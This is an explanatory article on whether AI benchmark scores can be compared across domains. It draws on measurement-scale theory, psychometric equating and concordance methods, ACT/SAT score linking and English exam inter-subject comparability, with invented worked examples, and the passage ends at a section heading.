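# Can AI capability levels be compared across modalities and task domains?

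## What does it mean to be equally capable in two different domains?

An AI model's capability is what it can do when given a task. Developers and outside testers estimate it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They usually publish a percentage score for each domain, such as mathematics, biology or cybersecurity. Readers then compare scores across domains and conclude that a model is better at programming than at biology, or that two models have become equally dangerous in different fields. Whether such conclusions mean anything depends on how the scores were produced and which comparisons they can support. Psychologists, philosophers and economists worked out much of this problem decades before language models existed.

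Ordinary talk about "equal capability" runs together five claims that need different support:

- **Two models on one test.** Model X answers as many questions of a mathematics benchmark correctly as model Y.
- **Two tests of one ability.** X's 70% on one mathematics benchmark is worth as much as Y's 55% on a harder one.
- **Two domains.** X is as capable in mathematics as Y is in biology. (X and Y may be the same model.)
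- **Two modalities.** X reads a chart as well as it reads the same figures in a sentence. A modality is the form of a task or its answer: text, image, speech, video or action on a screen.
- **Two threshold labels.** X is at a "High" level in biology and Y at a "High" level in cybersecurity, under a safety framework in which a company describes the levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards.

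Comparing two models on one test is easy, because both answer the same questions and are scored by the same rule. Educational testing has developed methods, such as equating and concordance, for relating scores on two tests of the same ability. Comparing capability across two domains is harder, because the tests measure different abilities and may have no questions in common.

### Scores, items and constructs

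An item is a single question or task in a test. A score is the result of applying the scoring rule to the answers, most often the percentage correct. The construct is the ability the test's makers want to measure, which is distinct from the score.

*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) uses a thermometer to explain the difference between a score and a measurement. The height of the mercury column is a score. People accept it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat. Nobody has a comparable account of how 86% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, relates to an amount of knowledge or intelligence. Truong and Koyejo adopt a strict definition of validity from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom: a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. By that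 standard, "biology ability" has to be something real that produces the answers before anyone can compare its level with that of "mathematics ability". On an older and less strict view, validity is a matter of how much evidence supports the intended reading of a score.

A benchmark's name is weak evidence of what it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 53 models rank on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks with the same label, such as reasoning or knowledge, often ranked the models no more similarly than benchmarks with different labels did. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks. The labels may be wrong, or some general ability may drive most scores regardless of label. In either case, comparing a score labeled "biology" with one labeled "mathematics" may not compare ability in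 those two domains.

It can also be unclear which system a score measures. Knowledge tests normally test the model alone, but tests of multi-step computer work usually test it together with a scaffold, the surrounding software that lets it search, use tools and recover from errors. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on evaluation records, points out that an ability estimated from such tests is partly due to the scaffold. A programming score and a biology score for "the same model" may therefore describe two different systems. Prompt wording also affects scores. BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, has a "complete" and an "instruct" version, and the same model gets different scores on the same items.

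### What the numbers can bear

Even if both tests measure the abilities they are named after, we still need to know how much information their scores carry. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) introduced the standard classification, which sorts scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing any of the information they represent.

An *ordinal* scale represents only order, so any change that keeps the order is allowed. The usual example is the hardness scale for minerals, where squaring all the numbers from 1 to 10 would lose nothing. An *interval* scale also represents the size of gaps, so the only changes allowed are multiplying every number by a positive constant and adding another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A *ratio* scale also has a true zero, so only multiplication by a positive constant is allowed, as in converting inches to centimetres.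 A rod of 60 centimetres is twice as long as one of 30, but water at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as water at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. Stevens also had a *nominal* scale, whose numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts.

As a count of answers, a percentage of correct answers is a ratio scale, since 80 right answers are twice as many as 40. As a measure of ability, it is at best ordinal. It may rank systems correctly, but nobody has shown that going from 40% to 50% takes the same increase in ability as going from 80% to 90%. Stevens classified intelligence scales as ordinal, though he conceded that psychologists often got useful results by averaging the scores.

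Some AI researchers aim for interval or ratio scales. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) illustrates an interval scale with a hypothetical capability score from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together. The zero of such a score is arbitrary. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) checks for a ratio scale, whose zero is not arbitrary. Its items are sequences to continue, and it rates their difficulty by how many bits a reference model needs to describe them. On a ratio scale, changing the reference model should change only the unit. Compared with using Qwen3-14B as the reference, the abilities of the twelve systems tested came out about 1.46 times as large with the smaller Qwen3-8B and about the same with Phi-4-reasoning. The paper offers this only as a side check. If the result holds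 up, there is a ratio scale for sequence puzzles, but it remains unclear how a level on that scale compares with a level in biology.

### The test of meaningfulness

The philosopher Patrick Suppes used the classification of scales to test whether sentences are meaningful. In *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, Suppes (1959) concluded that a claim made with measured quantities is empirically meaningful only if its truth value stays the same under every allowed change of scale. For example, "the mass of the sun is at least ten times that of the earth" is true in every unit, whereas "the mass of the sun is greater than a million" has no truth value until someone names a unit.

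Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, give an example with temperatures. Yesterday's maximum was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's is 110, so today's is 1.10 times yesterday's. In Celsius the same temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15. The claim "the ratio is 1.10" therefore has no definite truth value. A claim about the ratio of two *differences* in temperature does have one, because the arbitrary zero cancels out.

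Arithmetic on ordinal test scores fails in a similar way. In an example from Suppes, a psychologist divides each person's score on a new test by their age to predict who has the higher IQ. A seven-year-old scores 3 and a twelve-year-old scores 7, which gives 0.43 and 0.58. But if the scores only rank people, the 3 can be relabelled as a 6, which is still below 7. The quotients become 0.86 and 0.58, so the prediction reverses even though neither person has changed.

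The same reasoning applies to two domains. Write a(X) for the number that a test in domain A gives to model X, and b(Y) for the number that a test in domain B gives to model Y. The claim "X's level in A is at least Y's level in B" then becomes

a(X) ≥ b(Y).

Let φ be an allowed change of the A scale and ψ an allowed change of the B scale, both increasing. Since different people built the two scales from different items, φ and ψ need not be the same. These changes preserve rankings within a domain, since for any third model Z, a(X) ≥ a(Z) holds exactly when φ(a(X)) ≥ φ(a(Z)) holds, and likewise in B. But they can reverse a comparison between domains. Suppose a(X) = 5 and b(Y) = 3, so the claim a(X) ≥ b(Y) is true. Doubling every number in B while leaving A alone turns the claim into 5 ≥ 6, which is false, even though neither model has changed.

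Doubling the scores in one domain is an allowed change on ordinal, interval and ratio scales alike, so better measurement within each domain doesn't make scores comparable across domains. Weight and height both have excellent ratio scales, and it still makes no sense to ask whether someone's weight is at least as great as their height. The comparison would be meaningful if there were a reason the two scales had to change together. If φ and ψ, the functions that rescale the two domains, must always be the same, then the score of 5 stays above the score of 3.

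Economists met this problem when they tried to compare the well-being of different people. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) describe it by rescaling each person's well-being with an increasing function, chosen independently for each person. This preserves the order of well-being levels within one person's life but not between people, just as in the argument above about domains. They review Kenneth Arrow's proof that no satisfactory rule can combine separate individual rankings into one social ranking, and Amartya Sen's extension of it to cases where each person's well-being has an interval scale but comparisons between people are still missing. Of the combining rules they survey, only those that always follow a single individual can work with order alone. Among these rules, an overall ranking of models based only on their order in each domain would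 therefore have to copy one domain and ignore the rest. An average of benchmark percentages avoids this restriction by assuming that a point in one domain is worth a point in another, which is the kind of comparison in dispute.

Some statements about two domains do survive independent changes of scale. They compare patterns rather than levels:

| Type of scale | Allowed change of a number x | Meaningful within one domain | Meaningful between two domains with separate scales |
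|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | X ranks above Z | The models rank in the same order in both domains |
| Interval | ax + b, with a > 0 | The gap between X and Z is twice the gap between Z and W | That ratio of gaps is larger in A than in B |
| Ratio | ax, with a > 0 | X's level is twice Z's | X exceeds Z by a larger factor in A than in B |

The claim that models rank in the same order in mathematics and biology is either true or false. Even if it is true, it does not imply that the leading model is as good at mathematics as it is at biology.

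### A worked example

Comparing benchmark scores across domains depends on how hard each benchmark's items are. Suppose model X scores 80% on a mathematics benchmark and model Y scores 60% on a biology benchmark. X appears better at mathematics than Y is at biology. If the makers of the mathematics benchmark then replace its items with harder ones, X might score 50% and appear worse, although its abilities haven't changed. The ranking within mathematics can stay the same. A weaker model Z that scored 70% on the old items might score 35% on the new ones, still behind X.

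X's 80% and Y's 60% are percentages of different lists of questions, so they do not share a unit. How hard each list is depends on the people who wrote it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) accounts for this by modeling a score as an S-shaped function of the *difference* between a model's capability C and a benchmark's difficulty D. With the simplest such curve, the logistic with a slope of one, X's 80% on the old mathematics test puts it 1.39 units above that test's difficulty. Its 50% on the new mathematics test puts it level with that test's difficulty, so D has risen by 1.39 while C has stayed the same. Y's 60% puts it 0.41 units above the difficulty of the biology test. Comparing X with Y also requires the distance between the difficulties of the mathematics and biology tests, which cannot be calculated from the two scores.

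Such changes happen in practice. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, keeps adding new contest problems, so older models were tested on 713 or 880 problems and newer ones on 1,055. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter warns that when the pool of items changes, ability estimates from different periods are not directly comparable without equating, which is a problem even within a single domain.

### What could tie two scales together

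Most people would agree that a model that can prove new theorems but cannot name the parts of a cell is better at mathematics than at biology. They would judge this from knowing that few people can prove new theorems and many schoolchildren can label a cell, not from comparing two percentages. The comparison can be true or false because it relies on these facts about human ability, which come from outside the two tests.

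An *anchor* is whatever two tests share that lets their scores go on one scale. Choosing one is partly a matter of convention, as it was in physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Ernst Mach noticed that thermometer fluids expand at different rates, and that the ratio between those rates changes as the temperature rises. He thought there was no fact about which fluid expands evenly until scientists settled on a standard one. Realists about measurement answer that different instruments often agree because they respond to the same property. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) takes a view closer to Mach's, that many scales and units rest on consensus and on reference points familiar to people, such as freezing and boiling water.

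For AI capabilities there are five main candidates:

- **The same test-takers.** If one group of models or people takes both tests, "equally capable" means standing at the same place within that group; the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for each model computed from many benchmarks, relies on overlaps of this kind.
- **The same items.** If both tests contain the same tasks, perhaps in two different forms, it means succeeding on those tasks equally often.
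- **Human time.** It means managing tasks that take a skilled person equally long.
- **A human population.** It means doing better than the same share of a stated group of people.
- **Consequences.** It means making an equal amount of harm or benefit possible, which requires a scale of severity, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examines whether the severity scales in existing safety tests support more than an ordering.

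Each anchor gives "equally capable" a different meaning. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that scores based on different theories of capability represent different constructs and are not directly comparable. For example, a model that outscores 90% of university graduates in both mathematics and biology is equally capable in the two relative to that population. But if the hardest mathematics problems it can solve take a specialist five hours and the hardest biology problems take twenty minutes, it is far more capable in mathematics as measured by human time.

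## When can scores on one test be converted into scores on another?

Educational testing has used shared test-takers and shared questions as anchors for about a century. During the First World War, the US Army gave recruits an intelligence test, the Army Alpha, in several versions to prevent cheating. Psychologists then had to work out whether the same score meant the same thing on each version. According to *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), they had described the two standard methods for converting scores by 1923. Any method that relates scores on one test to scores on another is called linking. Linking methods differ in how similar the tests have to be and in how people may use the converted scores.

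### Prediction, scale aligning and equating

In the early 1990s the psychometricians Robert Mislevy and Robert Linn sorted links between tests by strength into equating, calibration, projection and moderation. *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), a chapter of the US National Research Council's school testing report *Uncommon Measures*, explains these categories. In 2006 Paul Holland and Neil Dorans regrouped links by purpose into prediction, scale aligning and equating.

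Prediction, which Mislevy and Linn called projection, has the weakest requirements. It estimates a test-taker's score on one test from their score on another, and the two tests need not measure the same thing. Colleges predict students' grades from admission-test scores this way. An AI company could likewise predict a model's biology score from its mathematics score to avoid running the biology test. Even if such predictions were usually close, they wouldn't show that the two scores represent equal ability.

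Scale aligning makes two sets of scores comparable by giving them the same distribution in some group. If the tests measure the same ability but differ in length or difficulty, this is called calibration. A school might use a short form of a test for screening and report the results on the long form's scale. If the tests don't measure quite the same ability, the result is a concordance, a table that pairs the scores reached by equal shares of a group. Psychometricians don't all use "concordance" in the same way. Holland and Dorans use it only for tests of similar abilities, and call the link "battery scaling" when the tests measure different abilities, like the sections of one exam. *Suggestions for the Evaluation and Use of Concordance Results* (Hanson, Harris and colleagues, 2001) uses it for any link between tests that measure different things, which would include mathematics and biology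 tests.

Equating is the strictest kind of link between two tests. It lets people use the scores interchangeably for any purpose. Publishers equate the versions of a single test so that students who get an easier version have no advantage.

Moderation, the weakest of Mislevy and Linn's categories, links scores on different tests taken by different groups. Testers match the scores either statistically or by asking experts which performances are equally good. The National Research Council considers such links valid only for very general comparisons.

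### What equating requires

Dorans, in *Linking Scores From Multiple Instruments*, gives five requirements:

1. **Same construct.** The two tests measure the same ability.
2. **Equal reliability.** They measure it with equal precision, so that luck plays no larger part in one score than in the other.
3. **Symmetry.** If 60 on test X converts to 70 on test Y, then 70 on Y converts to 60 on X.
4. **Equity.** Test-takers have no reason to prefer one test to the other.
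5. **Population invariance.** The conversion comes out the same whichever group of test-takers supplies the data.

Moses adds equal conditions of measurement, meaning the same instructions, timing, aids and scoring. For an AI model, these conditions would include the prompt and the scaffold.

The requirements depend on one another. The National Research Council repeats an old piece of advice among testers that a student who expects to do badly should choose the less reliable of two tests, because its larger margin of error gives a better chance of an undeservedly high score. So two tests can measure the same ability and still fail the equity requirement just because one is shorter and therefore less reliable.

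No real pair of tests meets the requirements exactly. Hanson and colleagues cite Frederic Lord's 1980 proof that full equity is impossible unless both tests are free of error or are already parallel, in which case they hardly need a conversion. Testers therefore treat the requirements as ideals and ask how far each link falls short of them. A link between a mathematics test and a biology test falls short of the first requirement, however good the data are.

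### Separating difficulty from ability

A test score depends on both the test's difficulty and the test-taker's ability, so linking two tests requires data that separate difficulty from ability.

In the *single-group design*, everyone takes both tests. Any difference between the two sets of scores comes from the tests, because the group's ability is the same. Researchers can also calculate how strongly the scores correlate, which gives some evidence of whether the tests measure the same thing. But people get tired, or learn something from the first test that helps them on the second. Researchers can estimate these effects by having half the group take the tests in the opposite order.

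In the *common-anchor design*, one group takes X, another takes Y, and both answer an extra set of questions, the anchor test. If the first group does better on the anchor test, part of its advantage on X is due to ability rather than easier questions. One method, chaining, converts X scores to anchor scores using the first group's results, then anchor scores to Y scores using the second group's. It assumes that each conversion would have been the same in the other group. The data can't confirm this because neither group took both X and Y.

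The anchor has to represent both tests. Moses cites a long-standing rule that it should have at least 20 questions or a fifth of the test's length, with content and average difficulty like those of the tests. Such an anchor isn't hard to write for two algebra tests, but there is no obvious one for a mathematics benchmark and a biology benchmark, because a short set of questions that represents the mathematics would not represent the biology. Item response theory can link tests using less complete data than either design needs, but Dorans points out that it requires stronger assumptions, often including that a single ability explains all the answers.

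### Matching percentile ranks

The most common way to build a concordance is the *equipercentile* method, which pairs scores that have the same percentile rank. The percentile rank of a score is the share of the group that scored lower, plus half the share that got exactly that score. Write F(x) for the percentile rank of score x on test X, and G(y) for the percentile rank of score y on test Y. The Y score that matches x is then

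e(x) = G⁻¹(F(x)).

F converts the score x into a percentile rank, and G⁻¹, the inverse of G, finds the Y score with that percentile rank. If 65 on X and 72 on Y both have a percentile rank of 80%, then 65 converts to 72. Reversing the steps converts 72 back to 65, so the method is symmetric.

A simpler method matches only the average and the spread of the two sets of scores. With averages μ_X and μ_Y and standard deviations σ_X and σ_Y, it converts x to

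μ_Y + (σ_Y / σ_X)(x − μ_X).

So a score one standard deviation above average on X becomes a score one standard deviation above average on Y.

Both methods work on any two lists of numbers. Hanson and colleagues note that some function always matches the two distributions in the group that supplied the data, even if individuals' scores on the two measures are unrelated. For example, either method could produce a plausible-looking table that converts students' mathematics scores into shoe sizes. The existence of a concordance is therefore no evidence that the paired scores represent equal amounts of anything.

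Prediction by linear regression uses almost the same formula, with the correlation r as an extra factor:

μ_Y + r(σ_Y / σ_X)(x − μ_X).

When the correlation r is below 1, regression pulls the predicted score towards the average. This makes sense for prediction, because the person with the best score on one test probably doesn't have the best score on the other. But it also makes regression asymmetric, so regression can't produce a table of equivalent scores. If r is 0.8, someone two standard deviations above average on X has a predicted Y score 1.6 standard deviations above average, but someone 1.6 above average on Y has a predicted X score only 1.28 above. Converting a score to the other test and back multiplies its distance from the average by r², so it returns to its starting point only if the correlation is perfect.

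### Ten models in mathematics and biology

In an invented example, ten AI models take a mathematics benchmark and a biology benchmark. Developers trained Models 6, 9 and 10 mainly for mathematics, and the other seven for general use. The last two columns show each mathematics score converted to a biology score by the equipercentile method, with and without the three mathematics models in the group.

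| Model | Mathematics score | Biology score | Mathematics score converted to biology, all ten models | Mathematics score converted to biology, seven general models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 38 | 35 | 35 |
| 2 | 30 | 35 | 38 | 38 |
| 3 | 38 | 52 | 40 | 50 |
| 4 | 47 | 50 | 48 | 52 |
| 5 | 55 | 66 | 50 | 63 |
| 6 (mathematics) | 60 | 40 | 52 | – |
| 7 | 64 | 63 | 58 | 66 |
| 8 | 72 | 78 | 63 | 78 |
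| 9 (mathematics) | 76 | 48 | 66 | – |
| 10 (mathematics) | 85 | 58 | 78 | – |

Model 7 scored 64 in mathematics, and six of the ten models scored lower. Counting Model 7 itself as half, its percentile rank is 65%. The biology score with the same percentile rank is 58, which also has six models below it, so 64 in mathematics converts to 58 in biology. Among only the seven general models, five scored below 64 in mathematics, and the biology score with five models below it is 66. Removing the three mathematics models therefore raises the converted score by 8 points, although Model 7 and both benchmarks are unchanged.

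Whether Model 8 is equally capable in mathematics and biology depends on which models are used for the conversion. It scored 72 in mathematics and 78 in biology. Among the seven general models, a 72 in mathematics converts to a 78 in biology, so Model 8 is equally capable in both. Among all ten models, 72 converts to 63, so Model 8 is clearly better at biology. Both conclusions are correct for their own group. A mathematics score of 72 is less impressive when the group includes models trained to excel at mathematics, so it converts to a lower biology score.

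The same data show the difference between a concordance and a prediction. The correlation between the two sets of ten scores is 0.59. Model 10's 85 in mathematics converts to 78 in biology, because each is the top score. Regression predicts a biology score of only 64 for a model with 85 in mathematics, and for a model with 64 in biology it predicts 65 in mathematics, 20 points below where we started. (Model 10's real biology score was 58, so in its case the prediction was much closer than the concordance.)

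### Two checks on a link

One standard check asks how much a score on one test reduces our uncertainty about the score on the other. With no information about a model, the best guess at its biology score is the group average, and the typical error is the standard deviation. If we know its mathematics score, regression multiplies that error by √(1 − r²), so the share of uncertainty removed is

1 − √(1 − r²).

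The uncertainty in predicting one test score from another falls slowly at first as the correlation between the tests rises. A correlation of 0.7 removes only 29% of it, and removing half takes a correlation of about 0.87. In *Correspondences Between ACT™ and SAT® I Scores*, Dorans (1999) proposes a reduction of one half as the minimum for a concordance, but concedes that any cutoff is arbitrary. Below that minimum, he recommends publishing only predictions.

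Moses has since worked out the equivalent formula for people who use the aligned score itself as the prediction. The share of uncertainty removed is then 1 − √(2(1 − r)), which is one half at a correlation of 0.875 and zero at 0.5. Below 0.5, using the concordance to predict a biology score would be less accurate than always guessing the average.

Among the ten models, the correlation of 0.59 removes 19% of the uncertainty by Dorans's formula and 9% by Moses's, so the table fails either way. Among the seven general models, the correlation is 0.94, which removes about 66% by either formula. That table passes, but largely because we left out the models that didn't fit the pattern. A high correlation in a selected group doesn't show that the link will hold for new models.

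The other check measures population invariance directly. Researchers compute the link separately in each subgroup and see how far the results lie from the link for everyone. Write e_g(x) for the conversion in subgroup g, w_g for that subgroup's share of the whole group, and e(x) for the conversion in the whole group. The root-mean-square difference at score x is

RMSD(x) = √( Σ w_g [e_g(x) − e(x)]² ) / σ_Y.

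A mathematics score of 64 converts to a biology score of 58 using the link for all ten models, and to 66 using the link for the general models. For the three mathematics models, drawing a straight line between their scores gives about 42. The results for the general and mathematics models therefore differ from the result for all ten by 8 and about 16 points. General models make up 0.7 of the group and mathematics models 0.3, so the root-mean-square difference is √(0.7 × 8² + 0.3 × 16²) = 11.0 points, or 0.85 of a standard deviation of the biology scores.

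Testers often compare such differences with half a reporting unit, roughly the size at which a difference starts to change reported scores. For scores in whole percentages that is half a point, so a difference of 11 points is 22 times as large. The 11-point figure still understates the disagreement between the subgroups, whose conversions of 64 are 24 points apart. Moses mentions this weakness of the index and the remedy of comparing subgroups directly with each other.

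### The ACT and the SAT

American colleges accept either of two admission tests, the ACT and the SAT, so they need a way to compare applicants who took different ones. The current concordance, a table for converting scores between the tests, dates from 2018, when ACT, which runs the ACT, and the College Board, which owns the SAT, announced it jointly (ACT, 2018). They used the scores of nearly 600,000 students in the graduating class of 2017 who had taken both tests. Students who take both are not typical, so the two organisations weighted the data to make it more representative of everyone who takes either test.

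The Louisiana Board of Regents' *2018 Concordance Tables for ACT & SAT* matches an ACT mathematics score of 30 to 700 on the SAT's mathematics section, and an 18 to 500. Dorans's 1999 concordance matched an 18 to 440. The College Board had redesigned the SAT in between and the students were different, so both tables could be right. The change shows how much a concordance depends on the versions of the tests and the group of students it was based on.

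Dorans's study also shows which pairs of scores are related closely enough for a concordance. Among 103,525 students who took both the SAT and the ACT between 1994 and 1996, the overall scores correlated at 0.92, so knowing one score removes about 60% of the uncertainty about the other. The two mathematics scores correlated at 0.89, and both pairs met his standard for a concordance. The SAT verbal score correlated at only 0.83 with ACT reading, and the ACT science score at about 0.75 with each of the other section scores, so Dorans offered predictions for these pairs instead.

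Dorans required similar content as well as a high correlation. The ACT English score correlated at 0.87 with the SAT total, just above the cutoff, but he thought few people would call the SAT total a measure of English, since half of it is mathematics. Similarly, if two AI benchmarks in mathematics and biology were strongly correlated, we could easily predict a model's biology score from its mathematics score, but the mathematics benchmark still wouldn't test biology.

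Moses reports that even the link between the ACT's summed score and the SAT's verbal and mathematics total differs between men and women and between ethnic groups. This is largely because mathematics makes up a quarter of the ACT sum but half of the SAT total, so a group that is relatively strong in mathematics does better on the SAT than a conversion table shared by all groups would predict.

In its *SAT and ACT Comparison*, the College Board tells users to read a converted score as the same rank within a group of students who took both tests at about the same time, not as a perfect prediction. It also warns them against basing decisions on a converted score alone, combining sections of the two tests into one total, or converting averages. Converting an average can give a different result from averaging the converted scores. In the invented table for ten models, mathematics scores of 38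 and 72 average 55, which converts to 50, but the two converted scores, 40 and 63, average 51.5.

The publishers of the SAT and the ACT have disagreed about how much caution a conversion needs. After redesigning the SAT, the College Board promoted a converter between the new SAT, the old SAT and the ACT. Roorda (2016), then ACT's chief executive, objected that the College Board hadn't told users about several caveats.

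### Linking tests of different content

Colleges use the ACT and SAT for the same purpose, and the tests overlap heavily. The National Research Council looked at a harder case, the many achievement tests that American states and publishers had designed separately. In its chapter on links, the council warned that even two reading tests for nine-year-olds may cover different skills. A student could then do well on one and badly on the other, so linking the two tests would be of little use.

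The Anchor Test Study of 1972 and 1973 linked eight commercial reading tests at the request of Congress. About 200,000 students took part in the stage that set national norms. The researchers then linked the tests using 21 groups of about 5,000 students, each of whom took two tests. The links were reasonably accurate. They were similar for boys and girls but differed between racial groups. The study was already obsolete when it came out, mainly because the publishers had changed their tests.

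A study of 2,824 students from 99 North Carolina schools tried to link the state's mathematics test to the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal survey of what schoolchildren know. The link predicted statewide results with modest error. But the researchers had to adjust it by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups, so it was unsuitable for predicting individual students' scores. Hanson and colleagues similarly argue that converted score distributions are less risky to use than converted individual scores, and that both need evidence from the group in question. Comparisons of AI models are nearly always about individual models, and converted scores are least reliable for individuals.

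A link between two tests can also become inaccurate over time. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests than on the federal survey. The National Research Council attributes this to teachers focusing more on what the state tests measured once rewards and penalties depended on them, while the federal survey carried no such stakes. An old conversion table would therefore overstate how well students would do on the survey. The same could happen with AI benchmarks if developers tune their models for a well-known public benchmark and pay less attention to an obscure one.

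California dropped a plan that would have let school districts choose among several linked tests. Many experts doubted that the tests could be linked satisfactorily. Many people feared that districts would pick the test closest to their own curriculum, since high scores could earn schools money. An AI developer that chooses which benchmark results to publish could similarly pick the ones that favor its model.

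### Which requirements AI benchmarks meet

In some ways AI models are easier to test than students. The same model can take every benchmark, and if each run starts afresh, it doesn't get tired or remember the previous test. The single-group design is therefore cheap and clean. How much it can achieve depends on the benchmarks:

| Requirement | Two versions of one benchmark | A mathematics and a biology benchmark |
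|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Met, if both versions sample one pool of questions | Not met |
| Equal reliability | Met, if they are similar in length and difficulty | Achievable, by adding questions to the less precise benchmark |
| Equal conditions | Met, if prompts, tools and scoring are the same | Difficult, if the domains call for different tools |
| Symmetry | Met by the equipercentile method | Met by the equipercentile method |
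| Equity | Not met, if some models have trained on one version's questions | Not met, since specialised models do better on one benchmark |
| Population invariance | Plausible, and testers can check it across families of models | Not met, if the group mixes specialised and general models |

Equating is therefore a realistic goal for two versions of one benchmark, such as a public version and a secret one. Benchmark makers can improve reliability by adding questions. A score of 70% on 100 independent questions has a standard error of about 4.6 points from the choice of questions alone, compared with 1.4 points on 1,000.

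Population invariance raises a deeper problem for AI because it's unclear what the population is. The ACT and the College Board could weight their sample because each test is taken by a real population of students with known characteristics. The AI models in a comparison are the ones companies chose to build and testers chose to run, not a random sample from a larger population. A different list of models would be just as legitimate, and there is no statistical basis for deciding whether it should include three mathematics models, none, or twenty.

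The number of models is also small. Albano (2016), in *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to software for linking tests, notes that the equipercentile method is especially prone to sampling error because it estimates a separate value for every possible score. In the invented table, removing Model 8 alone would change the conversion of 85 in mathematics from 78 to 66. This happens because Model 8 has the highest biology score, and with only ten models a single score determines the conversions at the top of the table. Model 8 has this effect even though it isn't one of the specialised models and its mathematics score is 13 points below 85.

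Many models are also closely related, because companies release several sizes and versions of a model with much the same training. Ten models may therefore provide far less information than ten unrelated ones would. Suppose the developer of Model 10 released two more versions with identical scores. A score of 85 would again convert to 66 instead of 78, even though no model's abilities had changed. Testers could count each family of models once, but they would then have to decide which models belong to the same family.

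A concordance between a mathematics benchmark and a biology benchmark can still support the modest claim that a given score on one has the same rank as a given score on the other, among the models on a stated list at a stated date. This may be useful to someone choosing between those models, but it may not hold for a different list. Exam boards face a similar problem when they compare grades in different school subjects, because students choose which subjects to take.

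## How do exam systems compare results in different school subjects?

Pupils in England normally take GCSE exams in eight to eleven subjects at about age 16, and A level exams in three to five subjects, usually at 18. Every subject uses the same grades, so universities and school league tables often treat a B in physics as equal to a B in French, although the two exams share no questions. Published research on whether such grades are equal dates back to at least 1928, according to *Inter-Subject Comparability* (2015), a literature review by Ofqual, England's exam regulator.

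### The same pupils in two subjects

The simplest method, subject pairs analysis, compares the average grades in two subjects among everyone who took both exams. *Common examinee methods* (Coe, 2007) gives the example of 583,300 pupils who took GCSE English and mathematics in 2004. With grades numbered from 0 for a fail to 8 for an A\*, they averaged 4.76 in English and 4.46 in mathematics, which makes mathematics look 0.3 of a grade harder. Because the same pupils took both exams, general ability can't explain the gap, but better teaching in English could.

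The gap was 0.6 of a grade for girls and 0.04 for boys, so this comparison fails the test of population invariance. Many pairs of subjects also have few pupils in common. About 43,000 pupils took GCSE physics and 35,000 took media studies, but fewer than 1,300 took both, and they were probably not typical of either group.

### Kelly's correction

Averaging over all the pairs that include physics gives an overall figure for physics. But pupils tend to combine hard subjects with other hard subjects. If most physics pupils also take chemistry, their physics grades will look normal next to their other grades, even if both sciences are hard. In the 1970s A. Kelly, a researcher working on Scottish exams, dealt with this by repeating the comparison:

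1. For each subject, calculate how far its pupils' grades fall, on average, below their grades in their other subjects.
2. Add that amount to every grade in the subject.
3. Do the same with the corrected grades, and continue until the corrections shrink to zero.

In an invented example, eight pupils take two subjects each. Three take physics and chemistry, three take art and drama, and each of these six gets the same grade in both subjects. The seventh gets a 4 in physics and a 5 in art, and the eighth gets a 4 in chemistry and a 5 in drama.

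The four pupils who took physics did 0, 0, 0 and 1 grade better in their other subject, an average of 0.25, so every physics grade goes up by 0.25. Chemistry grades rise by the same amount, and art and drama grades fall by 0.25. The seventh pupil now has 4.25 in physics and 4.75 in art. These still differ by half a grade, so the second round's corrections are half as large.

| Round | Total correction, physics and chemistry | Total correction, art and drama | Estimated gap in difficulty |
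|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | +0.375 | −0.375 | 0.75 |
| 3 | +0.4375 | −0.4375 | 0.875 |
| Final | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The sciences are now estimated to be a full grade harder than the arts, twice the first-round estimate. But this estimate depends entirely on the two pupils who took one science and one arts subject. If those two happened to be gifted in the arts, the method would still raise everyone's science grades by half a grade. Without them, no method could compare the sciences with the arts from these grades, because no pupil would have taken both.

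### Subjects as items in one test

Kelly's method assumes that the step from a C to a B is as large as the step from a B to an A, and that steps are the same size in every subject. The Rasch model, the simplest model in item response theory, doesn't need these assumptions. Researchers treat each exam as one item in a large test, and each grade as a possible score on that item. They estimate one ability for each pupil and a separate difficulty for each grade in each subject. A pupil's chance of getting a grade rather than the one below it depends only on the difference between the pupil's ability and that grade's difficulty. A subject can therefore be harder than others at grade A but easier at grade C.

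Comparing subjects with item response theory usually requires assuming that a single ability underlies all the results. Coe judged that 34 GCSE subjects fit this assumption closely enough, but had to leave out many others, including some creative subjects. Ofqual reports that a single trait explained 83% of the variation in results across the 34 subjects.

It is not entirely clear what trait the Rasch model measures when it is applied to different subjects. Ofqual's *Inter-Subject Comparability of Exam Standards in GCSE and A Level* (2015), which applied the model to grades from 2010 to 2013, points out that the trait is whatever the included exams have in common, and that subjects with highly correlated results are likely to dominate it. Adding several more languages could therefore change the estimated difficulty of physics.

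### How large the gaps are

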